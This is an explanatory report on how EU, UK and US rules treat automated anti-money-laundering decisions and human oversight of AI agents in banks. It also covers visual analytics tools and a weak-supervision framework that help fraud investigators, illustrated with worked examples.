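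This personal liability also encourages officers to report too much. A nominated officer risks prison for missing a launderer, while the law protects reports made in good faith from civil claims. An officer with a doubtful case and ten minutes to consider it therefore has a strong incentive to file. As a result, the liability does more to prevent missed crime than to prevent mistaken suspicion.

### US rules on alerts and SARs

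The US has no general federal equivalent of Article 22. The federal rule on SARs requires "every bank" to report, but doesn't specify who at the bank must decide, or whether a person has to. The banking regulators' rules require management to tell the board of directors about SARs, but only after the bank has filed them.

The federal examination manual is clearly written on the assumption that people investigate and make the final decision, but it is a guide for examiners and creates no legal duties. Under the manual, examiners focus on whether the bank has an effective process for deciding on suspicious activity reports (SARs), rather than on each individual decision. US rules on alerts and SARs therefore do not require a human to make the final decision, although a bank's own procedures may.

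### FinCEN's proposal

On 7 April 2026, FinCEN proposed a rule that would go further towards judging the whole programme. According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), a bank would need internal policies and controls based on its risks, independent testing, staff training, and a compliance officer in the US.

The officer would be responsible for establishing and implementing the programme and overseeing day-to-day compliance. Unlike the UK's nominated officer, they would not have to decide on each suspicion. In its full proposal, FinCEN (2026) traces the location requirement to a law passed in 2021, under which "persons in the United States" must perform the duty to establish, maintain and enforce the programme. This provision is mainly about where the responsible people are, though someone might argue that it prevents a bank from handing the work to AI. FinCEN would still let staff abroad carry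 out some tasks.

The proposal distinguishes between a badly designed programme and a failure to carry out a good one. If a bank's programme is properly designed, FinCEN would generally take enforcement action only over a "significant or systemic failure" to implement it. At a bank that handles 40,000 alerts a year, ten wrongly dismissed alerts would probably not meet this standard, but leaving the whole queue unread for three months probably would. According to National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes Reforms to AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026), FinCEN accepts that even an effective programme won't stop every minor misuse. Examiners and auditors would also have to avoid substituting their own subjective judgement for the bank's.

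FinCEN's director would consider a bank's use of AI when deciding whether to take action against it. Buying an AI tool would not be enough, because the tool has to demonstrate that the programme is effective. In a 2018 joint statement, US regulators said that a pilot of new AML technology should not in itself lead to supervisory criticism, even if it failed. This protects a bank that runs a new model alongside its existing system and finds that the model is useless. But if the bank lets that model close real alerts and fails to file SARs as a result, it may still have broken the law.

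The proposal isn't in force. The comment period ended on 9 June. The Federal Reserve did not join the other banking regulators' matching proposal in April but published its own in July. The rules were still proposals on 26 October, when the law firm Morrison Foerster reviewed them in *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026). Banks would have 12 months to prepare once FinCEN issued a final rule, according to Mondaq's *FinCEN’s Revisions To AML/CFT Program* (2026), so the new requirements are unlikely to apply before late 2027.

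### Guidance on models and AI agents

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other US regulators issued *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. Model risk is the risk that a bank loses money or makes bad decisions because a model is wrong or staff misuse it. The document replaced both the general guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement specifically about anti-money-laundering (AML) systems. AML models now fall under the new general guidance.

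That guidance, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, is mostly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It isn't enforceable, though regulators can act if poor management of a model leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. It recommends "effective challenge", in which independent experts examine a model and have enough influence to get it changed. An expert in this role could have questioned the Dutch childcare-benefit model, which the employees checking applications had no power to change.

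The guidance also recommends comparing a model's results with actual outcomes. This is much harder for AML than for card fraud, because banks rarely learn whether a SAR was right. If a bank counts every SAR as a correct alert, it is only measuring whether its model agrees with its investigators. FinCEN says it shares banks' concerns about applying model-risk principles to AML programmes and plans to work with the banking regulators to address them, so even the general guidance may not apply to AML in its current form for long.

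The guidance does not cover simple fixed rules, generative AI or AI agents. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* (2026) reports that the regulators plan to ask for information on AI models, including agents. Meanwhile, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, published a framework for its examiners on 4 November 2026. The framework calls AI "Super Intelligence", the US government's new term. The OCC suggests that human oversight could increase with the harm a system might do, even if the technology is simple. A basic agent that can move money may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

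Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) summarises the framework's distinction between two kinds of human oversight. With a human in the loop, a person approves an action before it happens. With a human on the loop, a person monitors the system and can step in. An employee who watches a dashboard while an agent closes 2,000 alerts a day is on the loop. That employee has a realistic chance of stopping the agent if it starts closing every alert, but little chance of noticing one wrongly closed alert.

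According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), examiners may ask whether the people overseeing high-consequence uses have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. This is close to the ICO's test, but the OCC does not require it. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) lists systems that release fraud holds among the uses likely to attract attention. Releasing a hold can permanently lose a victim's money to a thief, whereas European data protection law is more concerned with the person whose account the bank has frozen.

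### One closed account under three sets of rules

Suppose a customer organises a trip for a football team. Fifteen teammates each send the customer £400, and the customer forwards the £6,000 to a travel agent the same afternoon. An AI model flags the account as a likely money mule account, one that criminals use to receive and pass on stolen money. The software freezes the account on Friday evening. The following week, the bank files a SAR and closes the account without using sensitive data.

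| | EU, from 10 July 2027 | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must review the closure? | A person who can change the result | Nobody, unless the customer asks | Nobody, under federal AML rules |
| When? | Probably before it takes effect | After the request, with no fixed deadline | The bank decides |
| What does the customer learn? | The reasons, unless the SAR exception applies | That the bank made an automated decision and how to contest it, within the limits of secrecy law | Whatever the bank chooses to disclose, but not the SAR |
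| Who answers for a wrongful closure? | The bank, to its AML supervisor and the data protection authority | The bank, to the ICO and the Financial Ombudsman Service | The bank, to its regulators, though the customer has few ways to challenge it |

In the EU, the reviewer could call the customer, hear about the trip and ask for the travel agent's invoice. The review may not go that well, but someone has to consider the closure even if the customer never complains. The weekend freeze is a separate decision, and if its effect was serious, the bank would need one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR.

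In the UK, the customer has to start the process. They may not know what to say, because it is a crime for the bank to tip them off about the suspicious activity report (SAR) if doing so is likely to harm an investigation. A cautious bank might say only that it closed the account after an automated check. The nominated officer must personally decide whether to file the SAR, but that duty doesn't cover the decision to close the account.

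A US bank may tell the customer more. Under the September 2026 statement from FinCEN and the banking regulators, it may ask where the £6,000 came from and explain the closure. The regulators accept that a customer may guess from this that a SAR exists. But the statement created no new duties, so the bank may also close the account without mentioning the football money. The customer could complain to a regulator, but the federal AML rules give them no right to a human review or to get the account back.

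### Judging the programme or the decision

Testing a whole programme can expose faults that a reviewer of individual alerts can't see, such as Starling Bank's incomplete sanctions screening or the bias in the Dutch benefits model. It also lets a bank move its investigators from thousands of obvious false alarms to the few cases that need several hours of work.

But a good overall result can hide serious harm to individuals. Say a bank's software closes 1,000 accounts a year, of which 970 belong to criminals and 30 to innocent customers. The bank then adds a human review. The reviewers save half of the innocent customers' accounts, but they also let 2% of the criminals keep theirs:

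- innocent customers who lose their accounts: 15 instead of 30
- criminals who keep their accounts: 2% of 970 ≈ 19 instead of none
- total errors: 34 instead of 30

The review has slightly increased the programme's total number of errors. A regulator who thinks cutting off an innocent person is much worse than missing a criminal would still want the review. Better data can't settle whether the review is worthwhile, because that depends on how much each kind of error matters.

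FinCEN's proposal gives more weight to catching criminals. The agency's director would consider how much useful information a bank provides to law enforcement. Mondaq likewise argues that the new rule should be judged by whether it produces better reports and helps law enforcement disrupt illicit finance. Neither standard measures the harm to customers, such as the football organisers, who lose their accounts. FinCEN must also consider the policy goal of extending financial services to people who lack them. This could help, but a bank can meet that goal by opening new accounts while still wrongly closing others.

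Requiring a person to take part in every decision is expensive, and a hurried reviewer may simply agree with the software. The UK's approach is to review a decision when the customer asks, which avoids much of this cost. Customers who contest a decision also often provide evidence the software didn't have. This approach works reasonably well for a frozen card, because the customer notices at once and can explain the purchase.

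It works much less well when the bank has filed a SAR, since the customer may not know what they need to disprove. When the police in the UK withhold the safeguards for an automated decision, they must already have a person reconsider it. There is a good argument for applying the same rule to banks that close an account after filing a SAR. In the example with 1,000 closures, even if every closure followed a SAR, one employee could spend an hour and a half on each and finish within a year.

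## WireVis, EVA and NEVA: visual tools for bank investigators

WireVis, EVA and NEVA are research tools that turn a bank's transactions into interactive charts. A team at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte built WireVis with Bank of America in 2007. A team led by the Vienna University of Technology later built EVA and then NEVA with Erste, an Austrian bank. Investigators at both banks had mostly worked from spreadsheets.

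All three tools use linked views, which are several charts of the same data on one screen. Selecting something in one chart changes the others, so an investigator who drags the mouse across October on a timeline sees only October's payments in the other charts.

Take an invented account that belongs to a small furniture shop. The bank's software raises an alert on one of its transfers, which looks like this in a spreadsheet:

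| Date | Amount | Receiver | Payment text | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October, 23:10 | €9,400 | A private account at the same bank | Gold fittings | 80 (alerts start at 70) |

The owner may have bought handles from a local craftsman. The shop has made hundreds of other payments, many about this large, and the investigator cannot tell from this row whether to worry.

### WireVis: accounts, keywords and time

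Much of the useful information in a wire transfer is free text, which people fill in however they like. *WireVis* (Chang, Ghoniem and colleagues, 2007) describes how Bank of America's investigators dealt with this. They kept a list of keywords that might indicate risk, such as the names of certain countries, and read through the matching transfers in a spreadsheet. Filtering by keyword removed up to 90% of transfers but could still leave tens of millions a year (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2008, *Scalable and interactive visual analysis of financial wire transactions for fraud detection*).

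WireVis keeps the keywords and replaces the spreadsheet with four views. The largest is a heatmap, a grid with a column for each keyword and a row for each group of accounts. A cell's colour is stronger the more often that keyword appears in the group's transfers. The software groups accounts with similar keywords because a grid with a row for each account would have tens of thousands of rows, too many to read. The investigator can open any group to see its accounts. A row with colour in every column probably represents a bank or a large company, which the investigator can usually ignore.

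A second view draws lines between keywords that occur in the same transfer. A line between "Paris" and "France" is expected, but one between two words with no obvious connection is worth checking. The third view, Strings and Beads, is a timeline in which each string is an account or group and each bead represents transfers on a particular day. Double-clicking a bead opens the original records.

In the furniture shop's case, the investigator points at "gold" in the heatmap, and the matching beads light up on the timeline. All of them date from September or later, whereas a shop that had always sold gold fittings would have beads throughout the year. The spreadsheet contains the same dates, but the investigator would have had to think of filtering by "gold".

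The fourth view is search by example. The investigator picks an account, clicks the keywords that matter and moves a slider to set how closely other accounts must match. With the shop as the example and "gold" as the keyword, WireVis finds a florist who also started paying for "gold fittings" in September, an unusual purchase for a florist. A score for the shop's transfer could not have led the investigator to the florist, and the investigator didn't have to define a suspicious pattern in advance.

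The search works only if the criminals use words on the bank's list, so it would miss a third business that writes "consulting" on its payments.

### EVA: what went into the score

EVA is about how a payment compares with the same customer's past behaviour. As Leite, Gschwandtner and colleagues (2017), in *EVA*, explain, Erste's software builds a profile of each account from its past transactions. It compares every new payment with that profile in several ways, gives each comparison a sub-score and combines these into one overall score. The bank keeps the formula secret, so suppose that it simply averages four sub-scores. The shop made a second, smaller transfer to the same private account that evening:

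| Sub-score | €9,400 transfer | €2,900 transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual amount | 60 | 12 |
| New receiver | 100 | 100 |
| Unusual time of day | 90 | 90 |
| Many payments that day | 70 | 70 |
| Overall (average) | 80 | 68 |

The smaller transfer falls just short of 70 and raises no alert.

EVA displays the sub-scores as parallel coordinates. Each sub-score has its own vertical axis, and each payment is a line that crosses every axis at the height of its sub-score. Payments above the alert threshold are red. Most of the shop's history forms a band of lines near the bottom. The two October transfers run together far above this band and separate only at the amount axis. Only one of them is red, but an investigator can see that they probably have the same explanation. The investigator can also see that the amount was the least unusual thing about the alerted transfer, which isn't visible from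 its overall score of 80.

The other views include a timeline of daily totals, a chart of amount against overall score, and a ranking of who received the most money from the account. After six weeks, the private account already ranks second among those receiving money from the shop. EVA also has an ordinary table, because the investigators were used to one.

At Erste, the investigator next calls the customer. The shop's owner confirms making both transfers. This rules out the kind of fraud EVA's designers had in mind, in which someone else uses the account, but the owner could still be laundering money.

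Sub-scores also give investigators the reason the software picked a case, which the Dutch benefits staff didn't have. If a "foreign country" sub-score kept causing alerts on customers who send money to their families, investigators could notice and complain. They couldn't fix the problem in EVA, which has no controls for changing each sub-score's weight. One investigator who tested EVA asked for such controls.

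### NEVA: following the money to other accounts

Some activity looks normal in each account and strange only when an investigator sees the accounts together. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Analytics of Anomalous User Behaviors*, call this collective behaviour and distinguish it from one person's unusual behaviour. EVA mostly shows one account at a time. All three investigators who tested it asked for a network view, which Leite, Gschwandtner and colleagues (2020) built in *NEVA*.

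NEVA draws senders as circles and receivers as squares, and joins accounts that have paid each other. Accounts with alerts are red or orange, and those without are blue. When the investigator clicks on an account, NEVA shows the accounts it has transacted with directly, and then the accounts those have transacted with. A timeline shows the selected account's payments as triangles, which point up for money sent and down for money received.

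The bank's data covered 77,000 accounts, far too many to draw. NEVA therefore starts with the accounts that have alerts and adds any account that has transacted with at least two of them. Leite and colleagues call such an account a "man-in-the-middle". If it also sends money, the software repeats the search from that account.

The investigator clicks on the furniture shop. The private account that received its money is blue, since it has never had an alert. But lines also run to it from the florist and from a garage, both of which have had alerts of their own. The garage writes "consulting" on its payments, so the keyword search missed it. The timeline for the private account shows what happened on 14 and 15 October:

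- received from the shop: €9,400 + €2,900 = €12,300
- received from the florist: €4,700
- received from the garage: €3,000
- total received that evening: €20,000
- sent to one other account the next morning: €19,500

The owner of the private account may be a straw person, someone with a clean record who receives money for a person who isn't legally allowed to have it. The owner could also be a bookkeeper shared by the three local businesses, but a bookkeeper would have little reason to pass on 97.5% of the money overnight. A spreadsheet of the shop's payments would have shown the money reaching the private account, but not where it went next.

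Leite and colleagues found a similar triangle in the bank's real data. Two accounts with alerts had sent large sums to each other and to a third account without alerts. In another case, an account without alerts had received money from three alerted senders. Its payments led to seven more accounts without alerts, and further investigation confirmed that they were part of a larger fraud. The same display can also reduce suspicion. One account linked two fraudulent senders, but the timeline showed that it had received only €30 from each, with nothing before or after.

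Investigators can also draw a pattern, such as two businesses that pay the same account, and NEVA finds every match. In an earlier study that Leite and colleagues cite, only 20 of the nearly 200 possible ways to link four accounts occurred in the data. NEVA therefore greys out any addition to the drawing that would match nothing. This prevents pointless searches, but it also limits investigators to patterns among the accounts that NEVA has already selected.

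### What the evaluations measured

| | WireVis | EVA | NEVA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | One Bank of America executive | Three fraud investigators from Erste | Six potential investigators from Erste |
| Data | A year of anonymised wire transfers | 413 accounts with 1.1 million transactions | 661 accounts with 1.5 million transactions |
| What they did | Watched a video of the tool and interpreted it | Three tasks, in about 18 minutes on average | Four tasks, in about 12 minutes on average |
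| Main result | One transfer that seemed worth investigating | 77 "insights" and one missed fraud | 178 "insights", plus several missed accounts and false alarms |

Chang and colleagues designed WireVis for investigators who couldn't install it because of their office's security rules. James Price, a senior vice president in the bank's AML division, watched a video during a conference call instead. The researchers had replaced the real keywords with numbers. Keyword 58 appeared only in the second half of the year. One transfer containing it was for about $3 million, while the others with that keyword were for hundreds of thousands at most. The sender had made no other transfer all year. None of these facts would have justified an investigation alone, but together they did. Chang and colleagues don't report how the case ended, and the transfer could have been for something legitimate, such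 as buying a house.

The EVA study was more realistic because fraud investigators used the tool themselves. They had never seen it before and thought aloud as they worked. One of them noticed a large payment that had no alert but went to the same receiver on the same day as several flagged payments. He confirmed it as a fraud the software had missed, and the bank adjusted its alert system as a result. Leite and colleagues say this would have been nearly impossible to spot without EVA. That seems too strong, since sorting a spreadsheet by receiver would also have put the payment next to the flagged ones. An investigator might never have thought to do that, but the study had no comparison group to test this.

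An "insight" in these studies is something a participant noticed or wondered about, such as a connection between two charts. The researchers sorted insights by type, and more than half of those in the EVA study came from connecting different views or variables, which suggests that people used the linked charts together. The count does not measure how many of the insights were correct.

The EVA tasks also concentrated on two accounts that the bank already knew to contain fraud, so they did not test whether the tool helps people clear an innocent customer. Leite and colleagues did ask the NEVA participants to find false alarms. One participant filtered for small payments and, within a few minutes, judged many of the remaining accounts to be false alarms. That would be very useful if correct, but thieves also use small payments to test stolen cards, and the study doesn't report an independent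 check of those judgements.

No participant in the three evaluations worked through the same cases with a spreadsheet for comparison, so the results don't show how many more frauds a bank's staff would catch with these tools, how many innocent customers they would spare or how much time they would save. Leite and colleagues conclude that NEVA improves the quality and speed of investigations. Their experiment did not test this, although the participants' enthusiasm makes it plausible.

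The most impressive figures in the EVA paper come from a comparison of two fraud-scoring methods, which didn't involve any charts. Compared with the bank's old rule, which flagged payments above a certain amount, the profile-based score found 500% more confirmed frauds and would have prevented 86% of potential losses. The test data contained only 24 confirmed frauds among 1.1 million payments, so "500% more" can mean at most 24 frauds instead of four.

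### From suspicious transfers to an explanation

Suppose the investigator has now found the shop, the florist, the garage and the private account. They still have to work out what these people are doing. Brumar, Molnar and colleagues (2024), in *A Typology of Decision-Making Tasks for Visualization*, distinguish this step from the earlier ones. They divide decisions into three tasks:

- "Choose" means comparing the options and taking the best. The investigator picks which of 40 alerted accounts to open first.
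- "Activate" means keeping every option that meets a standard, judging each one separately. The investigator marks which of the shop's transfers are suspicious, which could be all of them or none.
- "Create" means producing something new. The investigator forms the theory that the three businesses are inventing purchases so that they can pass on criminal cash.

Brumar and colleagues use WireVis as one of the examples in their typology. An investigator who wants to discover an unknown method of fraud first chooses promising accounts, then activates the transfers that look unusual and checks them against criteria such as amount, keyword and date. From these, the investigator creates an explanation of how the fraud works. Brumar and colleagues conclude that WireVis helps with choosing and activating but does not directly support the final "create" step. Remco Chang, the first author of the WireVis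 paper, is one of the colleagues who reached this conclusion.

None of WireVis's four views lets the investigator write down a theory, or note that the September start date supports it and that a delivery note for real fittings would count against it. They have to keep this in their head or in another document. If the shop's owner then produces an invoice, the investigator has to remember which conclusions depended on there being no invoice.

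Search by example helps a little, because the investigator can check whether a suspected pattern occurs in other accounts. NEVA's drawing tool helps more, because the investigator can draw a simple theory of how accounts work together, such as three businesses that pay one person. But the same drawing would fit three shops that pay their landlord, so the investigator still has to add the purpose of the payments, the evidence for it and any innocent explanation.

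The typology is a way of analysing designs. Brumar and colleagues tested it in interviews with nine visualisation experts and did not watch investigators use WireVis. All nine experts were able to use the typology to describe tools they had built themselves, which is decent evidence that the three tasks are a useful vocabulary for designers. The interviews did not test whether investigators would produce better explanations with more support. A framework for supporting the whole investigation, also from 2024, tries to provide that support.

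When they built EVA, Leite and colleagues similarly suggested recording which filters led investigators to confirmed frauds, so that inexperienced colleagues could reuse them. This would preserve some of what a good investigator knows, but it would also pass on their habits. For example, colleagues who reused a filter that shows only foreign payments would miss domestic fraud.

### Crowded networks, red lines and limited time

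Networks grow quickly. If every account deals with 30 others, there could be 30 + 900 = 930 accounts within two steps of the furniture shop, and a third step could add 27,000 more. To keep the diagram readable, NEVA shows only accounts with alerts and those with suspicious connections, so a laundering ring doesn't appear if none of its accounts has ever set off an alert. Launderers can hide more easily in new accounts, because the software can't score an account properly until it has a history. Leite and colleagues acknowledge this and say that the bank uses other algorithms for new accounts.

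The trail can also end where the bank's own data ends. If the private account had been at another bank, the investigator would have seen the €12,300 leave the shop, but not the €19,500 that left that account the next morning. The problem is worse for wire transfers because, as Chang and colleagues point out, a bank often just passes money between people who aren't its customers.

Colour and size can mislead as well. Red lines help investigators find the flagged payments, but the colour only repeats the software's result and adds no new evidence, which could encourage automation bias. One EVA participant said he would also select the dots around the red ones in case the system had missed some. NEVA draws an account larger the more connections it has among the selected accounts, on the theory that this makes it more suspicious, so a landlord with many tenants could look like a ringleader. In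 WireVis, one very active account can darken the cell for its whole group, so the designers added a small chart showing each account's contribution. None of the three studies tested how much such features influence people's judgement, although other experiments have examined how fraud analysts respond to AI scores and explanations.

In the earlier example of six reviewers and 10,890 alerts, each alert got about five minutes, while tasks took 18 minutes in the EVA study and 12 in the NEVA study. Those tasks weren't ordinary alerts, so the comparison is rough, but a bank would probably keep tools like these for cases that survive triage. Computing time was also a problem in 2008, when WireVis took 57 seconds to regroup 7 million records on an ordinary desktop. But Bank of America staff told Chang and colleagues that people spent up to 80% of their time writing database queries, so even a slow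 chart might have saved time.

Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software, has tried to make such displays quicker to read. Feliciano, Costa and colleagues (2024) combined interactive charts with automatic highlights and short comments written by a large language model. For the furniture shop, an investigator might read in a comment that two late-night payments went to a new receiver, instead of having to compare lines on four axes. Such a comment also directs attention even more strongly than a red line does. If it leaves out the invoice that explains the payments, a hurried investigator may not look for it.

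*DigitalTraces* (2025), another Feedzai tool, brings together evidence that is otherwise scattered across several programs. It stacks timelines of a customer's online banking sessions, devices, transactions and account information so that events from the same moment line up. The investigator could see whether the shop owner's usual phone was logged in at 23:10 on 14 October, to help check the owner's story before or after the call. Two fraud analysts tried the tool on an invented case and found it intuitive. A bar chart of the customer's fraud records appears at the top of the screen. These records are relevant, but seeing them first could let an old false accusation bias how the investigator reads everything below.

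## A 2024 framework for supporting the whole investigation

WireVis, EVA and NEVA can lead an investigator from the furniture shop to the private account that received its money, but they help much less with deciding whether the money is criminal. *Aiding Humans in Financial Fraud Decision Making* (Chatzimparmpas and Dimara, 2024) proposes a system that would support both steps. Investigators would turn their criteria for judging a case into simple rules, the software would train AI models on those rules, and investigators would revise the rules as they learned more.

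*Aiding Humans in Financial Fraud Decision Making* is a short poster abstract from the IEEE VIS 2024 conference by Chatzimparmpas and Dimara, visualisation researchers at Utrecht University. It reports no user study, and it describes what each part of the framework should do without showing that the parts work together. Its premise that the law requires people to make the final decision in anti-money-laundering (AML) cases is too broad, since the EU's AML Regulation will require human intervention only in some decisions. But the design would be just as useful wherever a bank chooses to have people decide.

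### What the alert leaves out

The furniture shop's score of 80 came entirely from its payments. To find out whether the "gold fittings" exist, an investigator might also look at:

- the shop's website, to see whether it sells anything with gold fittings
- the company register, to see whether the shop, the florist and the garage share an owner
- sanctions lists, for the person who received €19,500 the next morning
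- the law, to see what the bank must report

The investigator has to combine all this by hand. Chatzimparmpas and Dimara argue that visual tools mostly help with isolated parts of the job, and that each gives the investigator one more thing to read. One of their examples is *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection* (2018), which presents two dashboards for a fraud team. One ranks the features behind a prediction by importance and shows how the prediction would change if a feature had a different value. The other shows the model's reasoning as a flow diagram of simple rules. An investigator could use either dashboard to see why the shop scored 80, but not to find out whether it had bought any fittings.

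### Four stages of a decision

The framework divides an investigation into four stages, intelligence, design, choice and review, and investigators can go back to an earlier stage at any time. Herbert Simon, who studied decision-making in organisations, set out these stages in 1960, and Gao and Xu applied them to AML in 2009.

Intelligence means collecting evidence and putting it into a form that software can use. Language models can do some of this with text. Verhagen and Chatzimparmpas (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Visual Analytics for Investigating Illicit Activities*, used them to label two weeks of radio messages in a fictional case, so that the investigator had fewer to read. The investigator has to supply other evidence, and for this the framework relies on input visualisations, which people use to add or change data rather than just view it. The idea is old, and the 2024 paper *Input Visualization*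 analyses 50 examples.

*DARE*, a longer 2026 paper by Chatzimparmpas and Dimara, suggests that an investigator could sketch a suspected path of money on a network diagram, mark one account as an "unusual intermediary" and have the software search for similar paths. NEVA already lets investigators search by drawing, but here the software would also store the investigator's judgement as data. In the shop's case, the investigator could draw a line between the florist and the garage and label it "same owner, company register". The bank's payment records don't contain that link, but a rule could then use it.

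The layout of an input display can influence what people enter. *Position Paper* (2025) lists visual structures such as axes and grid lines, and eye-catching features such as the longest bar, as possible sources of bias. If investigators rated their own suspicion on a slider that started at the bank's score of 80, many would probably leave it near 80, so an empty box would be safer.

In the design stage, people normally invent options to choose between. Chatzimparmpas and Dimara concede that AML offers little scope for this, because the options are to flag a client or not. This slightly understates the choices, since an investigator can also hold a payment or ask the customer a question. The investigator also has to construct an explanation, the step that Brumar and colleagues found missing from WireVis. The display would let the investigator check the collected data and test what-if scenarios.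 For example, if the owner of the private account is the three businesses' bookkeeper, the payments from three unrelated trades no longer look odd, but the overnight transfer of €19,500 still does.

The investigator commits to a decision in the choice stage. The display shows which criteria apply to the client and whether each points towards fraud, instead of a single score. In an example from *DARE*, an analyst looks at a group of flagged accounts, sees that a rule about foreign shell companies counts for too much, and reduces its weight.

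In the review stage, investigators check which criteria led to good decisions and revise those that didn't. They can also feed convicted clients' cases back into the AI as "ground truth", meaning labels it treats as correct.

### Criteria as votes

An ordinary fraud model learns from past cases with known answers, but AML has few such cases, and people disagree about them. *Detecting Complex Money Laundering Patterns with Incremental and Distributed Graph Modeling* (2026) describes this kind of learning as almost infeasible for the problem. Chatzimparmpas and Dimara turn instead to weak supervision, which trains a model on labels produced by combining many imperfect rules. Ratner, De Sa and colleagues (2016) developed the method in *Data Programming*, and Ratner, Bach and colleagues (2017) built software for it in *Snorkel*.

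The rules are called label functions. A label function looks at a case and votes "fraud" or "legitimate", or abstains if it has no basis for a vote. ("Fraud" includes money laundering here.) An investigator looking at the private account might use these three, with accuracies made up for the example:

| Criterion | Vote on the private account | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Does it pass on more than 90% of its incoming money within a day? | Fraud | 0.8 |
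| Do three or more businesses in unrelated trades pay it on the same day? | Fraud | 0.7 |
| Has it ever had an alert? | Legitimate, because it hasn't | 0.6 |

An accuracy of 0.8 means that the function votes correctly on 80% of the fraudulent accounts and 80% of the legitimate ones. Nobody has to tell the software these figures. A generative model, the first of the framework's three AI models, can estimate them without knowing which accounts are fraudulent, by counting how often the functions agree. Two functions agree when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the agreement rates are:

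- 0.8 and 0.7: (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.2 × 0.3) = 62%
- 0.8 and 0.6: (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.4) = 56%
- 0.7 and 0.6: (0.7 × 0.6) + (0.3 × 0.4) = 54%

The software calculates the three unknown accuracies from the three agreement rates alone. The only other solution is 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, which would mean that all three functions are usually wrong. The software rules that out by assuming that they do better than a coin toss. With more functions and some abstentions, it looks for the accuracies that make the observed votes most probable.

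The generative model then combines the votes. The odds of fraud are the probability of fraud divided by the probability that the account is legitimate. A vote for fraud multiplies the odds by the function's accuracy divided by its error rate, and a vote for legitimate does the reverse:

- fraud vote, accuracy 0.8: 0.8 / 0.2 = 4
- fraud vote, accuracy 0.7: 0.7 / 0.3 ≈ 2.33
- legitimate vote, accuracy 0.6: 0.4 / 0.6 ≈ 0.67
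- all three: 4 × 2.33 × 0.67 ≈ 6.2

The probability that the account is fraudulent depends on the prior, which is how common fraud was to begin with. If half of all such accounts are fraudulent, the votes raise the odds from 1 to 6.2, a probability of 86%. If only 5% are fraudulent, the same votes raise the odds from 5/95 to about 0.33, a probability of 25%. Ratner and colleagues assumed an even prior in their basic model for simplicity. A bank that copied that assumption would greatly overstate the risk of nearly every client with votes like these.

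### Changing a criterion

The investigator reads the criteria and notices a problem with the third one. Launderers choose straw persons because they have clean records, so the lack of past alerts on this account means little. The investigator rewrites the function so that it abstains on such accounts.

Alternatively, suppose that the owner turns out to be a registered bookkeeper who works for all three businesses. The investigator keeps the third criterion but adds an exception for bookkeepers to the second, which now abstains. The results, with the accuracies left as they were, are:

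| Criteria | Odds multiplied by | Probability with a 50% prior | Probability with a 5% prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.2 | 86% | 25% |
| No vote for a clean record | 9.3 | 90% | 33% |
| Exception for bookkeepers | 2.7 | 73% | 12% |

Either change also affects every other account the criterion applies to. The exception for bookkeepers might clear 40 innocent bookkeepers and one who launders money. An investigator should see a list of the affected accounts before saving the change, and a bank would probably want a second person to approve it. The software would then re-estimate the accuracies, so results for accounts unrelated to bookkeepers could also change slightly.

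Chatzimparmpas and Dimara want investigators to be able to write rules based on the law as label functions, but a legal duty shouldn't be treated as a fallible vote that other evidence can outweigh. US banks, for example, must report cash transactions above $10,000, however innocent they otherwise look. *DARE* recognises that data can't validate criteria like this. The simplest solution is to apply them separately, after the votes.

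### Training a model on uncertain labels

Label functions cover only the patterns that someone thought to write down. The second AI model, which is discriminative, learns to predict the functions' combined votes from all of the client's data, so it can also label clients on whom every function abstains. In a medical example from Ratner and colleagues, a journal sentence linked magnesium to a muscle disease. None of their 33 functions voted on it, but a neural network trained on the functions' votes correctly identified the link.

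The labels for this training are probabilities, and many are close to a coin toss. The framework therefore uses a noise-aware loss. A loss is a penalty for a wrong prediction, and training adjusts the model to make the total as small as possible. The noise-aware version is the penalty the model should expect, given how uncertain the label is:

Total loss = Σᵢ [ pᵢ · ℓ(h(xᵢ), fraud) + (1 − pᵢ) · ℓ(h(xᵢ), legitimate) ]

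Here xᵢ is the data on client i, h(xᵢ) is the model's prediction, pᵢ is the probability of fraud from the votes, and ℓ is an ordinary loss. For the private account with its 25% probability of fraud, the commonly used logarithmic loss gives:

- prediction of 90% fraud: 1.75
- prediction of 1% fraud: 1.16
- prediction of 25% fraud: 0.56, the lowest possible

Training thus discourages confident predictions on cases where the criteria were inconclusive. If the bank instead rounded the 25% down to "legitimate", the model's loss would be lowest when it predicted no chance of fraud.

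Ratner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, adding unlabelled data improves a model like this at the same rate as adding labelled data improves an ordinary one. This is attractive for banks, which have plenty of unlabelled transactions. But one condition is that the client's data contain no information about whether the client is a fraudster beyond what the votes provide, which is unlikely for a bank account. For example, if none of the criteria use invoices, adding a million more transactions won't help the model detect fake invoices.

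The method has worked well elsewhere. In the user study for *Snorkel*, experts built models 2.8 times faster than with seven hours of hand labelling, and the models' predictive performance was 45.5% better on average. The tasks in *Snorkel* included finding medical facts in text and reading medical images. Researchers could check those results against known answers, but a bank often can't do that with suspected laundering.

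### Rules that the software suggests

The third model is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. It suggests new label functions and flags existing ones that conflict. The framework takes this approach from *Self-supervised self-supervision by combining deep learning and probabilistic logic* (Lang and Poon, 2020). Their system starts with a few functions, trains a network on them, and uses the network to find more. It adds some automatically, favoring those where the network is already confident. It also refers the features on which the network is most uncertain to an expert, because answers about those improve it the most. Lang and Poon reason that experts find it much easier to check a proposed rule than to think of one.

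They tested this on film reviews and questions from Yahoo, using the datasets' correct labels instead of experts. An investigator with 90 alerts a day might approve a rule because it sounds plausible, and automation bias would then affect every case the rule applies to.

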